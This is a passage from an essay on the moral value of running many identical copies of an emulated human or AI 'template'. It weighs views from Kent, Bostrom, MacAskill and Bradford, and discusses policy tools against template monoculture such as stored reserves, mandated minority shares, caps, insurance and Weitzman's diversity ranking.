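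The emulations run on sealed computers. Nobody watches them and they affect nobody outside, so the only reason to run them is that the lives are worth living. Each Alice lives in a simulated world full of interesting people, because a life alone might be miserable. (Anyone who thinks simulated friends would spoil her life can imagine the computers running a whole community instead.) Each run starts from the same scan and uses the same list of random numbers, so every Alice does and feels exactly the same things. None of them knows about the others.

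Kent describes three views of what the extra runs are worth. On the additive view, *N* good lives are worth *N* times as much as one, whoever lives them. *Replication inferiority* is the view that *N* runs of Alice's life are worth less than *N* different lives. *Replication futility* is the view that *N* runs are worth no more than one.

Which of these views is right affects how to spend money, because copying a scan would almost certainly be cheaper than making a new one. Suppose a scan costs $1 million, running one emulated life costs $10,000, and a charity has $100 million. The table shows the value of three ways to spend the $100 million, where one good life counts as 1. The two middle rows are invented examples of replication inferiority.

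| What copies are worth | 99 people, one life each | 50 people, 100 lives each | Alice, 9,900 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy counts fully (additive view) | 99 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| *N* copies are worth √*N* lives | 99 | 500 | 99 |
| The second counts for 1/2, the third for 1/3, and so on | 99 | 259 | 10 |
| Extra copies count for nothing (replication futility) | 99 | 50 | 1 |

On the additive view, the charity should scan only Alice, and on replication futility, it should scan as many people as it can. On the views in the two middle rows, it does best with a mixture. So someone who thinks copies are worth less than new people might still want a lot of copying.

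Kent gives two routes to replication futility. Someone might accept that the runs are separate lives but think that, once the universe contains Alice's life, repeating it adds nothing, even for Alice. Or the runs might not be separate lives. If experience depends only on how information is processed, the number of machines doing the processing may make no difference.

The case for replication inferiority rests mostly on a strong intuition. People enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because they get tired of oranges, but that reason doesn't apply to identical emulations of Alice, since nobody outside the computers meets them and none of them remembers an earlier run. Kent still finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He might be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but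 he would feel little gratitude for a promise to run exactly the same year again.

Fairness may also play a part, since Alice gets *N* lives and Bob gets none. That is a good reason to scan Bob, who is dying, but it gives a developer little reason to train a new model instead of copying an old one, because no existing individual misses out if the new model is never trained.

The computer engineer Wei Dai tested a similar intuition with a gamble. Suppose our world is a simulation running in step on 100 computers, and its owners are short of money. They can shut down 99 runs and safely keep the last one going, or take a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of ending them all. On average one run survives either way, so the additive view ranks the options equally. Dai prefers the safe option, on the grounds that extra identical copies add little value.

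This is weak evidence, because many people would probably make the same choice if the 100 worlds were all different, perhaps because they dread losing everything. A cleaner test would ask whether they would pay a small sum to keep the other 99 identical runs going. Dai also saw that the intuition could have an implausible consequence. If copies hardly matter as long as one survives, people should hardly mind dying if exact copies of them live on in other branches of quantum reality, but few people feel that way.

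### Two brains in pain

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom uses *Duplication* for the view that there are then two painful experiences, and *Unification* for the view that there is still only one, so the copy adds no pain. He finds Unification implausible, since torturing someone can't be less wrong just because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

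The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks it probably is. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause or prevent any experience.

Unification would also undermine science. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees, but far more will measure 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. Under unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it, so the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

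Kent points out that it can be hard to say how many times a computer is running a program, since one could think of each wire as two thinner wires side by side. Bostrom argues that imagining a line down the middle of every wire changes nothing, because current would still cross the line if something blocked one side. But if an insulator separates the two halves throughout the machine, each half could keep running on different inputs, and there are two minds. In cases between these two, part of an experience may happen twice and the rest once.

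Bostrom's argument is a good reason to reject Kent's second route to replication futility, which holds that the Alices share one life. It doesn't rule out the first route or replication inferiority. Someone can agree that a billion Alices have a billion separate lives and still think that a billion different people would have been better.

But pain also causes trouble for that position. If the billionth happy Alice is worth less than the first, the billionth tortured Alice seems to matter less too. The torturer would then have part of the excuse that Duplication was supposed to take away. Anyone who discounts copies of good lives therefore needs a separate reason for counting copies of bad ones in full.

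### Almost the same life

Copies doing real jobs would not live identical lives, but Kent argues that this matters less than it seems. Suppose an emulation of Alice's life is repeated exactly, except that one pixel in her field of vision is briefly the wrong shade, with no later effects. If an exact repeat adds no value, this one can add very little. Otherwise an AI trying to create as much value as possible could find the human who took the least computing power to emulate and run endless trivial variations on that person. So anyone who discounts perfect copies must also discount copies that are sufficiently alike.

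"Sufficiently" is hard to define. A row of a thousand lives could begin with Alice's and end with Bob's, with each life only slightly different from the next. A rule that sorts lives into "same" and "different" would break down somewhere along the row, so the discount would have to shrink gradually as lives became less alike. Kent considers what a gradual rule would need, including a measure of the distance between any two lives, and concludes that nobody claims to have a fully satisfactory one.

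Any measure that counts similar lives as worth less together could imply that some group of living people is worth less than an equal number of more varied people. Kent quotes "Little Boxes", Malvina Reynolds's song about doctors, lawyers and business executives who "all look just the same", and suggests that anyone happy to apply the idea to them should try applying it to their own group. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, who has an identical twin with an eerily similar life, asked whether he now had less moral worth than normal people.

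Kent suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely far apart, so that the discount never applies to them. He warns that arguments for a different measure could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise a group somebody dislikes. His rule protects people alive now, but it may not work for every population. If lives could differ in only ten ways, with ten distinguishable levels of each, there would be ten billion kinds of life, and any larger population would include two of the same kind. Real lives differ in far more ways, and Kent accepts that there may be more possible lives than people who could ever exist.

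Another way to protect existing people is to separate the question of which minds to create from what we owe them once they exist. Parents may hope their second child will be different from their first without thinking a similar child would deserve less care. Similarly, every member of a huge clan could have the same rights as anyone else, and the clan's size would matter only when deciding which mind to start next.

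### The case for copying the happiest mind

Total utilitarians think one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. If engineers found the mind that produces the most wellbeing per dollar spent on computers, a total utilitarian would want every spare computer to run copies of it.

William MacAskill's draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) shows that the argument for copies can rest on two principles, without adding up wellbeing. Under Pareto, one outcome is better than another if it contains the same people, somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

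Suppose three different people have wellbeing of 98, 99 and 100. By Pareto, raising the first two to 100 while changing nothing else is an improvement. Three copies of the best-off person would also have 100 each, so by Anonymity they are exactly as good as the improved trio, and therefore better than the three different people at 98, 99 and 100.

MacAskill thinks the conclusion is wrong, but Elliott Thornley, in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, found it obviously right. Replacing the copies with a varied population makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better, and Thornley asked what anyone could say to that person. He drew on an idea from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

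Another reader doubted that the copies could be so happy. The happiest person in a varied world has friends, and if everyone is a copy of her, those friends don't exist. Either her friendships are an illusion, or she has to live among copies of herself, which sounds dull. This is a good objection to copying one individual, but an owner could copy a whole happy town, and each copy would have real and varied friendships. The residents would then benefit from variety within their town, but not from the existence of a second kind of town.

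Maximising wellbeing also doesn't always require copies of one mind. If several kinds of mind are equally good at turning computing power into happiness, a total utilitarian has no reason to choose only one. But if one kind is even slightly better, a total utilitarian should give it all the computing power.

### A richer whole

MacAskill answers Thornley by asking what people would want in their own lives. Someone with an extremely long life could fill it with many wonderful experiences or repeat the single best one endlessly. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if they could never get bored. During the second-best moment, the person is a little worse off than she might have been, but her life as a whole is better. In his follow-up post, *The Saturation View*, MacAskill argues that utilitarians often treat the boundary between people as morally unimportant, so they should want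 variety across lives as well.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because someone who repeats one moment forever misses everything else, while each of the billion Alices has a whole adult life, with friends, ambitions and new experiences. Nobody lives all billion lives, so nobody experiences the repetition. Part of the intuition may come from imagining watching all of them.

*Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online discussion, considers judging a population by imagining that one person lives through every life in it. Varied populations come out better if that person wants variety, but populations that share one religion come out better if she wants to keep the same religion throughout. The method gives weight to whatever people want in their own lives, whether that is variety or sameness.

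Variety could also be good without being good for anybody. The philosopher G. E. Moore called something an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A melody can be beautiful although no single note in it is. In *Value Holism*, Chappell applies this idea to populations to resist Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. If the barely good lives are all alike, their monotony might explain why the smaller population is better. Kent makes a similar suggestion.

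MacAskill gives a formula for the value of variety, based on a map of all possible kinds of experience with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place on the map and at places nearby, but the value of any one place cannot exceed a fixed limit. In a simplified version, a place that receives *x* units of wellbeing is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Ten units in one place are then worth 0.91, while one unit in each of ten distant places is worth 5 altogether.

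In the version MacAskill prefers, places fill up very slowly, and a second copy is worth almost as much as the first. He gives an example where it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the limit. At that rate, even the trillions of ems in Hanson's scenario would be worth almost exactly what the additive view implies, so someone could accept the formula and have almost no objection to a template monoculture on that scale. The formula counts heavily against such a monoculture only if places fill up much faster, and nobody knows how to measure the rate.

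The formula also makes the value of a life depend on strangers' lives, and it can seem odd that how the ancient Egyptians lived should affect which lives are worth creating now. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) makes a broader objection of this kind to a theory that adds up the average wellbeing of each generation, because the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. MacAskill accepts some dependence on other lives. He thinks that if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

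An infinite universe is a more serious difficulty, as it was for Unification. Every place on the map might already be as bright as it can be, so nothing anyone did would make the world better. MacAskill leans towards using a kind of number that allows infinitely small improvements. Saving a life would then be better than letting someone die, but only by an infinitely small amount.

### The last Stradivarius

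In *The Value of a Life*, McGinn suggests that when we judge what a life is worth, we usually assume that the person has no duplicate. If someone exactly like you lived elsewhere, a life like yours would continue after your death. This raises the question of whether being unique makes something more valuable.

In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford argues that being different from other things of the same kind adds no value for its own sake. A toothbrush that comes out of the factory twisted like a corkscrew isn't precious just because it is unique. Some philosophers reply that uniqueness only enhances things that are already valuable, such as a rare violin. But people have some reason to bring about what is valuable, so this view implies that there is some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius instruments, because the last one would then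 be unique. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do this, not even one far outweighed by the loss of the others.

Bradford's alternative is *irreplaceable value*. Some properties that make a thing valuable, such as having been painted by Monet, can never belong to anything new. *Irreplaceable Value* (Bradford, 2024) gives the *Mona Lisa* as an example. If it were destroyed, more impressive new paintings could make up the amount of value lost, but they would not fully replace it. Irreplaceable value gives people a reason to preserve things, which gets stronger as fewer are left, but no reason to make unusual things.

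This would protect an original template more than its copies. Suppose a scanned woman has died. While her file exists, anyone with access can start another mind from it, so no fresh copy is irreplaceable. Deleting the last file would make new copies impossible. Her template is therefore worth storing even if no employer wants it, though this is no reason to run it. A copy that has lived for thirty years, however, has a history that no new copy could have.

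Bradford says her account doesn't fully explain the value of persons. On the traditional view, a person has a dignity that doesn't come in amounts, and has it because of something all persons share. If so, the most ordinary member of the largest clan would have it too.

### Miserable and cruel minds

Someone who simply wanted as many kinds of mind as possible would have to welcome minds in constant pain. *The Reified Referent*, a critique of MacAskill's view, warns that valuing variety may widen the gap between the best and worst experiences and reduce stability and perhaps tranquillity. MacAskill avoids the crudest version of this problem because in his formula only good experiences add value, and bad ones subtract it.

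MacAskill still has to decide whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. He compares a hell where everyone has a different torture with one where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first, and leans weakly towards thinking the varied hell is worse. But if repeated suffering counts for less, then adding more of one kind of torture to a world that already contains enough of it could be almost harmless. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering" and thinks the treatment of very bad worlds is the strongest argument against his view.

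The alternative is to count every instance of suffering in full, as Bostrom's example of the copied brain suggests. Good things would then have a maximum total value but bad things would not, so enough lives that are only slightly bad could outweigh any paradise. Even so, this seems the safer rule for an owner of templates. The owner would need a vast number of mildly unhappy copies for that to happen, whereas the other rule makes it less wrong to torture the copies that are already most numerous.

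Cruel minds are a harder case because they may enjoy themselves. A template for a prison guard who delights in humiliating people would add a new kind of pleasure to the population. The formula would subtract the prisoners' pain, but if the guard only imagined his victims, there would be nothing to subtract. Some people would say that such pleasure has no value or negative value. They want a variety of good minds, so they need to decide which minds are good before deciding how much variety to have.

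### If the choice of template is wrong

People have often been badly mistaken about moral questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that the wrong often wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims. They list several mistakes that people in a rich and peaceful future could make without noticing. One is to fill the world with identical, near-perfect lives when diversity matters morally. Such a future could lose almost all its potential value.

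They also describe three accounts of what makes a life go well. On the first, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. On the second, it matters whether people get what they want. The third adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present the three mostly give the same answers, because money, health and education make a life better on all of them. They could give different answers for designed minds. A "happiness machine" might feel constant bliss but have no friends or knowledge and nothing to achieve.

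Suppose the three accounts are equally likely to be right, and engineers have designed one template to be ideal on each. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that each template's life is worth nothing on the other two accounts. If one template fills every computer, there is a one-in-three chance of achieving all the possible value and a two-in-three chance of achieving none. If the three templates share the computers equally, the world is certain to achieve a third of it. The average is the same, so variety works here like insurance, which makes a total loss less likely without making people richer on average.

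One reader of Forethought's newsletter extended the point to consciousness. Nobody knows for certain which artificial minds feel anything, and if the only template turned out to feel nothing, its trillion copies would feel nothing either. A mixture of templates would make it less likely that every mind lacked feeling.

A mixture can also make harm more likely, as it does with hidden faults when a single failure can cause a disaster. If each design has an independent 10% chance of suffering in a way its makers can't detect, using three equally common templates instead of one cuts the chance that everyone suffers from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least a third suffer from 10% to about 27%. One template would be preferable to someone who thinks a large suffering class would be a disaster, however happy the rest were.

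A mixed population can do better than a single template if people can learn from the mixture and change it. In the example with three accounts of wellbeing, suppose that a mixed population has an even chance of working out which account is right, and if it does, gives all the computers to the right template. It would achieve two-thirds of what is possible on average, leaving aside the time spent finding out. Copies of a single template could also discover a mistake, but they would all start with the same assumptions. In a population of only happiness machines, for example, nobody would miss having friends or have much reason to ask whether the choice had been a mistake. If the copies noticed a mistake only one time in ten, they would achieve 40% on average.

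## What could keep many kinds of minds in use, and what would it cost?

A company that switches to a less popular template pays the whole cost of switching, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose 1,000 firms each produce $10 million of services a year with copies of the best template, and the second-best template would produce 5% less. If 200 firms switched, each would lose $500,000 a year. Suppose also that a fault has a 4% chance each year of stopping every copy of the best template for months, and that keeping those 200 firms running would reduce the damage by $5 billion. The switch would then save an average of $200 million a year, or $1 million for each firm that switched, twice what each one lost.

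But no firm has much reason to switch. If the $1 million is spread evenly over all 1,000 firms, the one that switches gets only $1,000 of it. A firm would keep far more if it could charge whatever its work was worth while its rivals were shut down, and the market might then supply enough variety on its own. However, a hospital can't charge whatever a desperate patient would pay, and long contracts fix many other prices in advance. Managers also get less blame for a failure that hits everyone, and governments are more likely to rescue a thousand failing firms than one.

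### What a reserve costs

If the second-best template is 5% less productive and does a fifth of the work, total output falls by 1%. Using it is still worthwhile if the yearly chance of a shared failure, multiplied by the loss the second template would prevent, exceeds 1% of a year's output. The table shows the chance at which the two are equal.

| Loss the reserve would prevent | Break-even chance of failure per year |
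|---|---|
| 2% of a year's output | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |
| 200% | 0.5% |

A complete, month-long stoppage costs about 8% of a year's output. If the reserve prevented half of that loss, such a stoppage would have to happen about every four years to justify the price. CrowdStrike's customers were nearly all back online within ten days, so a reserve this large would be a poor defence against such failures. It makes more sense against faults that take years to repair, as the corn blight did, or that do lasting harm. It would be a mistake where any single failure is a disaster, because a second template adds another way to fail.

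The cost could be much lower than 1% of output, since a reserve that did 1% of the work would cost only 0.05%. If the main template failed, its computers would be idle, and the owner of the reserve could start new copies on them within hours, whereas farmers can't multiply seed overnight. A small reserve might therefore prevent nearly as much damage as a large one, if its copies knew the current work and somebody had rehearsed the switch.

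Keeping a second-best template in use can also have drawbacks that output figures don't measure. If it works as a doctor and treats a fifth of patients, those patients get a slightly worse doctor, and someone has to decide who they are. A hospital could avoid this by having the best template treat everyone and using the second for second opinions. If the second template's mistakes were different enough, it might catch enough errors to justify the expense.

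### Storing spare templates

The cheapest measure is to store unused templates. Crop scientists already do this with seeds. Norway's Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened inside an Arctic mountain in 2008, stores backup copies for the world's genebanks free of charge. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026), the vault holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 genebanks.

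These backups have already been useful. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept the largest collection of Fertile Crescent crops, near Aleppo in Syria, according to ISAAA's *International Rescue Brings Syria's Seed Collection Back to Svalbard* (2020). War damaged the collection, and in 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal from the vault to replace it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Pole's Svalbard Global Seed Vault to Receive News Deposits*. The seeds weren't ready for immediate use, and Arab News reports that scientists planted them at new sites in Lebanon and Morocco so that research could resume.

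Templates would be cheap to store. At about $1 per terabyte per month, a typical price for online archive storage, a three-petabyte emulation would cost about $36,000 a year. The weights of a large AI model would cost a few dollars a month. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that gives no protection if the company fails.

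A stored template becomes outdated, so its owner would need to wake it and retrain it every few years. Genebanks have a milder version of this problem and regrow their seeds now and then to keep them alive. The owner would also have to store the software that runs the template.

Voluntary storage leaves gaps. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that Ukraine has sent about 10% of its national collection of over 154,300 samples. Seeds in the vault still legally belong to the institutions that deposited them, and the vault can't distribute them, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026). If the same rule applied to templates, a company could buy a rival's template, leave it in storage, and never let anyone run it again.

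### Requiring a minority share

American farmers who grow Bt maize, which makes a protein that kills certain insects, must make sure some ordinary maize grows with it. Suppose one insect in a million can survive the protein. If Bt maize covered every field, the few survivors would mate with each other and have resistant young. If a fifth of the land is a "refuge" of ordinary maize, about 200,000 ordinary insects survive for each resistant one, so a resistant insect will almost certainly mate with an ordinary one. Their young still die on Bt maize if resistance has to come from both parents. The usual refuge in the main maize-growing states was 20% for early varieties, and is 5% for many later ones that make several such proteins.

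The law requiring refuges is a better precedent for templates than the biology, because refuges work by keeping insects vulnerable and templates have no close equivalent. Each farmer loses some of the refuge crop to insects while the whole district benefits, so few would plant enough of it voluntarily. Farmers in Yunnan needed less persuading because mixed rice raised their own incomes. As with refuges, a government could require every hospital or power company to give at least 5% of its work to a template other than its main one.

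Such a rule is hard to enforce. In 2009 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, estimated that about a quarter of farmers with Bt maize broke at least one refuge rule. Seed companies later began mixing ordinary seed into the bag, so farmers comply by planting it. A service that runs templates could do much the same by sending one task in twenty to a different template. If companies chose which tasks to send, they might give the second template their least important work, and it would never learn the jobs that matter most in a crisis.

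### Caps, licences and second suppliers

Geer and colleagues proposed a cap on market share for operating systems, and banks in the United States already face one. A 1994 law stops a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. But a bank may grow past 10% by attracting customers, and the law exempts purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% in 2023 when regulators let it buy First Republic, which was failing. A cap on templates with a similar exception could let the largest one grow whenever a smaller one was failing.

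Ordinary competition law is a weaker tool here because it applies to companies, not templates. In the United States, it also lets a company gain a monopoly by having a better product, which is how the best template would win. A cap would have to limit each template's share of each critical job, because a template that does 5% of all work might still do all the work in air traffic control.

Compulsory licences force an owner to let others make copies for a set fee. In 2012 India let a local company, Natco, make Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib for a 6% royalty, and the price of a month's treatment fell by about 97%. A licence like this would limit what a template's owner could charge and make it harder for the owner to cut customers off. But it could make the monoculture worse, because people would make more copies of the best template if it were cheaper. Open templates have the same drawback,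 and they add variety only if people change them a great deal. The two Llama models made nearly all the same mistakes, which suggests that light retraining isn't enough.

Large buyers can insist on two suppliers. When IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processors in its early personal computers, Intel licensed AMD to make them. This protected IBM against a stoppage at an Intel factory but not against a flaw in the design, since both companies made the same chip.

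In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station in capsules of different designs, for up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned empty. Its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule.

Systems designed separately can still fail in the same situations. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to do the same job. Over a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A rule that requires two independent suppliers therefore also needs a test of whether their systems make different mistakes.

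### Insurance

Insurers could make popular templates more expensive to use by charging higher premiums. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, so claims average $10 million a year. If the risks are independent, claims will exceed $20 million only about once in 600 years, so an insurer can manage with that much set aside. If every firm uses the same template and they all fail together, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion set aside.

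If setting money aside costs the insurer 5% a year, each firm pays about $11,000 when the risks are independent and $60,000 when they are shared. A firm that moved to a rare template could save up to $49,000 a year, which might make up for a small loss of productivity.

This works only if insurers know which templates their customers use, including any inside software bought from others. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest shared losses. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Firms that expect a government rescue have little reason to buy insurance.

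### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could also try to train models whose errors don't overlap. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is different from training models to disagree. Two models can agree on almost everything and still be a good pair if they rarely fail on the same case. Forcing them to disagree may just add wrong answers.

Their proofs show that this can require more data. In the earlier example of a group that makes up one person in 10,000, a random sample needs about 46,000 people to bring the chance of missing the group down to 1%. Each further tenfold cut in that chance takes another 23,000 people.

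Dividing the data among several models doesn't get around this. If five firms each train on their own 10,000 people, the chance that all five samples miss the group is 0.7%, the same as if they pooled their data and all trained on the same 50,000 people. But with separate data, each firm has a 37% chance of training a model that can't recognise the group, compared with 0.7% with pooled data.

Splitting training data between models is more useful when many rules fit the data equally well and the training method may pick a bad one. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to argue that, in this case, two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than two copies of one model trained on all of it. They conclude that where joint failure would be catastrophic, less accurate but more independent models may be better.

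Many companies build on the same pretrained model, which adds another shared source of error. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes everything built on it fail a certain kind of case, and the other nine cause no failures. If three companies use separately trained base models, the chance that all three fail such cases is 0.1%. If they share one base model, the chance is 10%, so variety among base models may matter more than variety among the products built on them. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for yes-or-no classification and ran no experiments on language models.

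### Which templates to save first

Nobody could pay to keep every template in working order, so someone would have to choose. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for living species. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to measure the diversity of a whole collection from the distance, or degree of difference, between each pair of its members. The diversity *V* of a set *S* is

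*V*(*S*) = the largest value, over all members *i*, of *V*(*S* without *i*) + *d*(*i*)

where *d*(*i*) is the distance from *i* to its nearest relative in the rest of the set. A set with only one member gets a fixed starting value.

Suppose a company has templates of Ines and Tom, plus Ines II, a lightly retrained version of Ines. In this invented example, the two versions of Ines are 1 unit apart, Tom is 10 units from each, and the starting value is 10. The three together have a diversity of 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. Losing Tom would reduce it to 11, while losing either version of Ines would reduce it only to 20. An exact duplicate of any template would add nothing to the total.

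In *What to Preserve?*, Weitzman (1993) applied this measure to the 15 species of crane, using genetic distances and experts' guesses about extinction risk. The whooping crane, with one wild flock of about 150 birds, had a 35% chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years, compared with 1% for the sandhill crane. Yet the same small gain in survival chance was worth more than twice as much for the sandhill crane, because it has no close relatives and the whooping crane has several.

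He found something odder with two African crowned cranes, which are closely related to each other but only very distantly to all other cranes. Their chances of extinction were 19% and 6%. Changing those chances to 20% and 5% would cut the chance of losing both species from 1.14% to 1%. Expected diversity would rise, because losing both would end a whole lineage. If two templates are nearly identical, it may likewise be better to protect the safer one, provided that extra safety costs the same for both.

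Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, gave a ranking rule for a limited budget:

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

*D* is how distinct a species is, *U* is its direct value to people, Δ*P* is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and *C* is the project's cost. The projects with the highest *R* get money first. A template could count as surviving if it is still fit for work in 20 years. The numbers below are invented.

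| Template | *D* | *U* | Δ*P* | *C* (millions) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | $1 | 0.55 |
| Ines II | 1 | 9 | 0.40 | $4 | 1.00 |
| Tom | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | $5 | 1.60 |

A $5 million budget would all go to Tom, although he is the least useful of the three. If distinctness didn't count, Ines II would come first with 0.90, ahead of Tom with 0.60. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains that the best policy in this model always gives a few full protection and the rest minimal protection.

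The rule needs *D* and *U* in the same units, so somebody has to decide how much usefulness a unit of difference is worth. It also ignores how saving one species affects the others. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, argue that it therefore suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a natural habitat, where protecting the prey may also be the best way to save the predator. Working templates interact too. Paying firms to use Tom takes work away from Ines II, and two templates that check each other's work are worth more as a pair. So the rule is better for choosing which templates to keep in storage than for choosing which ones employers should use.

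### Fake variety, borders and the right to copy

If a law rewards variety, suppliers will offer the cheapest kind that counts. A company could make ten lightly retrained versions of Ines and register them as ten templates. Weitzman's measure would give the extra versions very little credit, but only if regulators measured the right kind of difference. Regulators could compare the templates' mistakes on a secret test and change the questions often, since a supplier that knew the questions could train its versions to differ on those. But Jo and colleagues found that estimates of how much models' errors overlap depend heavily on the comparison chosen.

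Rivals abroad could ignore the rules and use only the best template. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a one-off loss of 1% of output equals about four months' growth. The loss could compound in Hanson's scenario, where the economy doubles every few weeks. If 1% lower productivity meant 1% slower growth, a country that kept a reserve of other minds would double 99 times while its rival doubled 100 times, leaving it half the rival's size. At three weeks per doubling, that would take less than six years. Countries could limit the rules to hospitals, power stations and other services that face little foreign competition. Other countries might then rely on those reserves in a crisis without having paid for them, as firms do within one country.

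If copies are people, a cap on one template's share starts to look like a limit on who may have children. Capping its share of certain jobs would interfere less than capping how many copies may exist. A subsidy for rarer templates would forbid nothing, though copies of the popular mind would still lose some jobs to the subsidised ones. Paying employers to make up a 5% productivity gap on a fifth of the work would cost about 1% of the total bill, and taxpayers would bear that cost instead of the firms that use the rarer templates.
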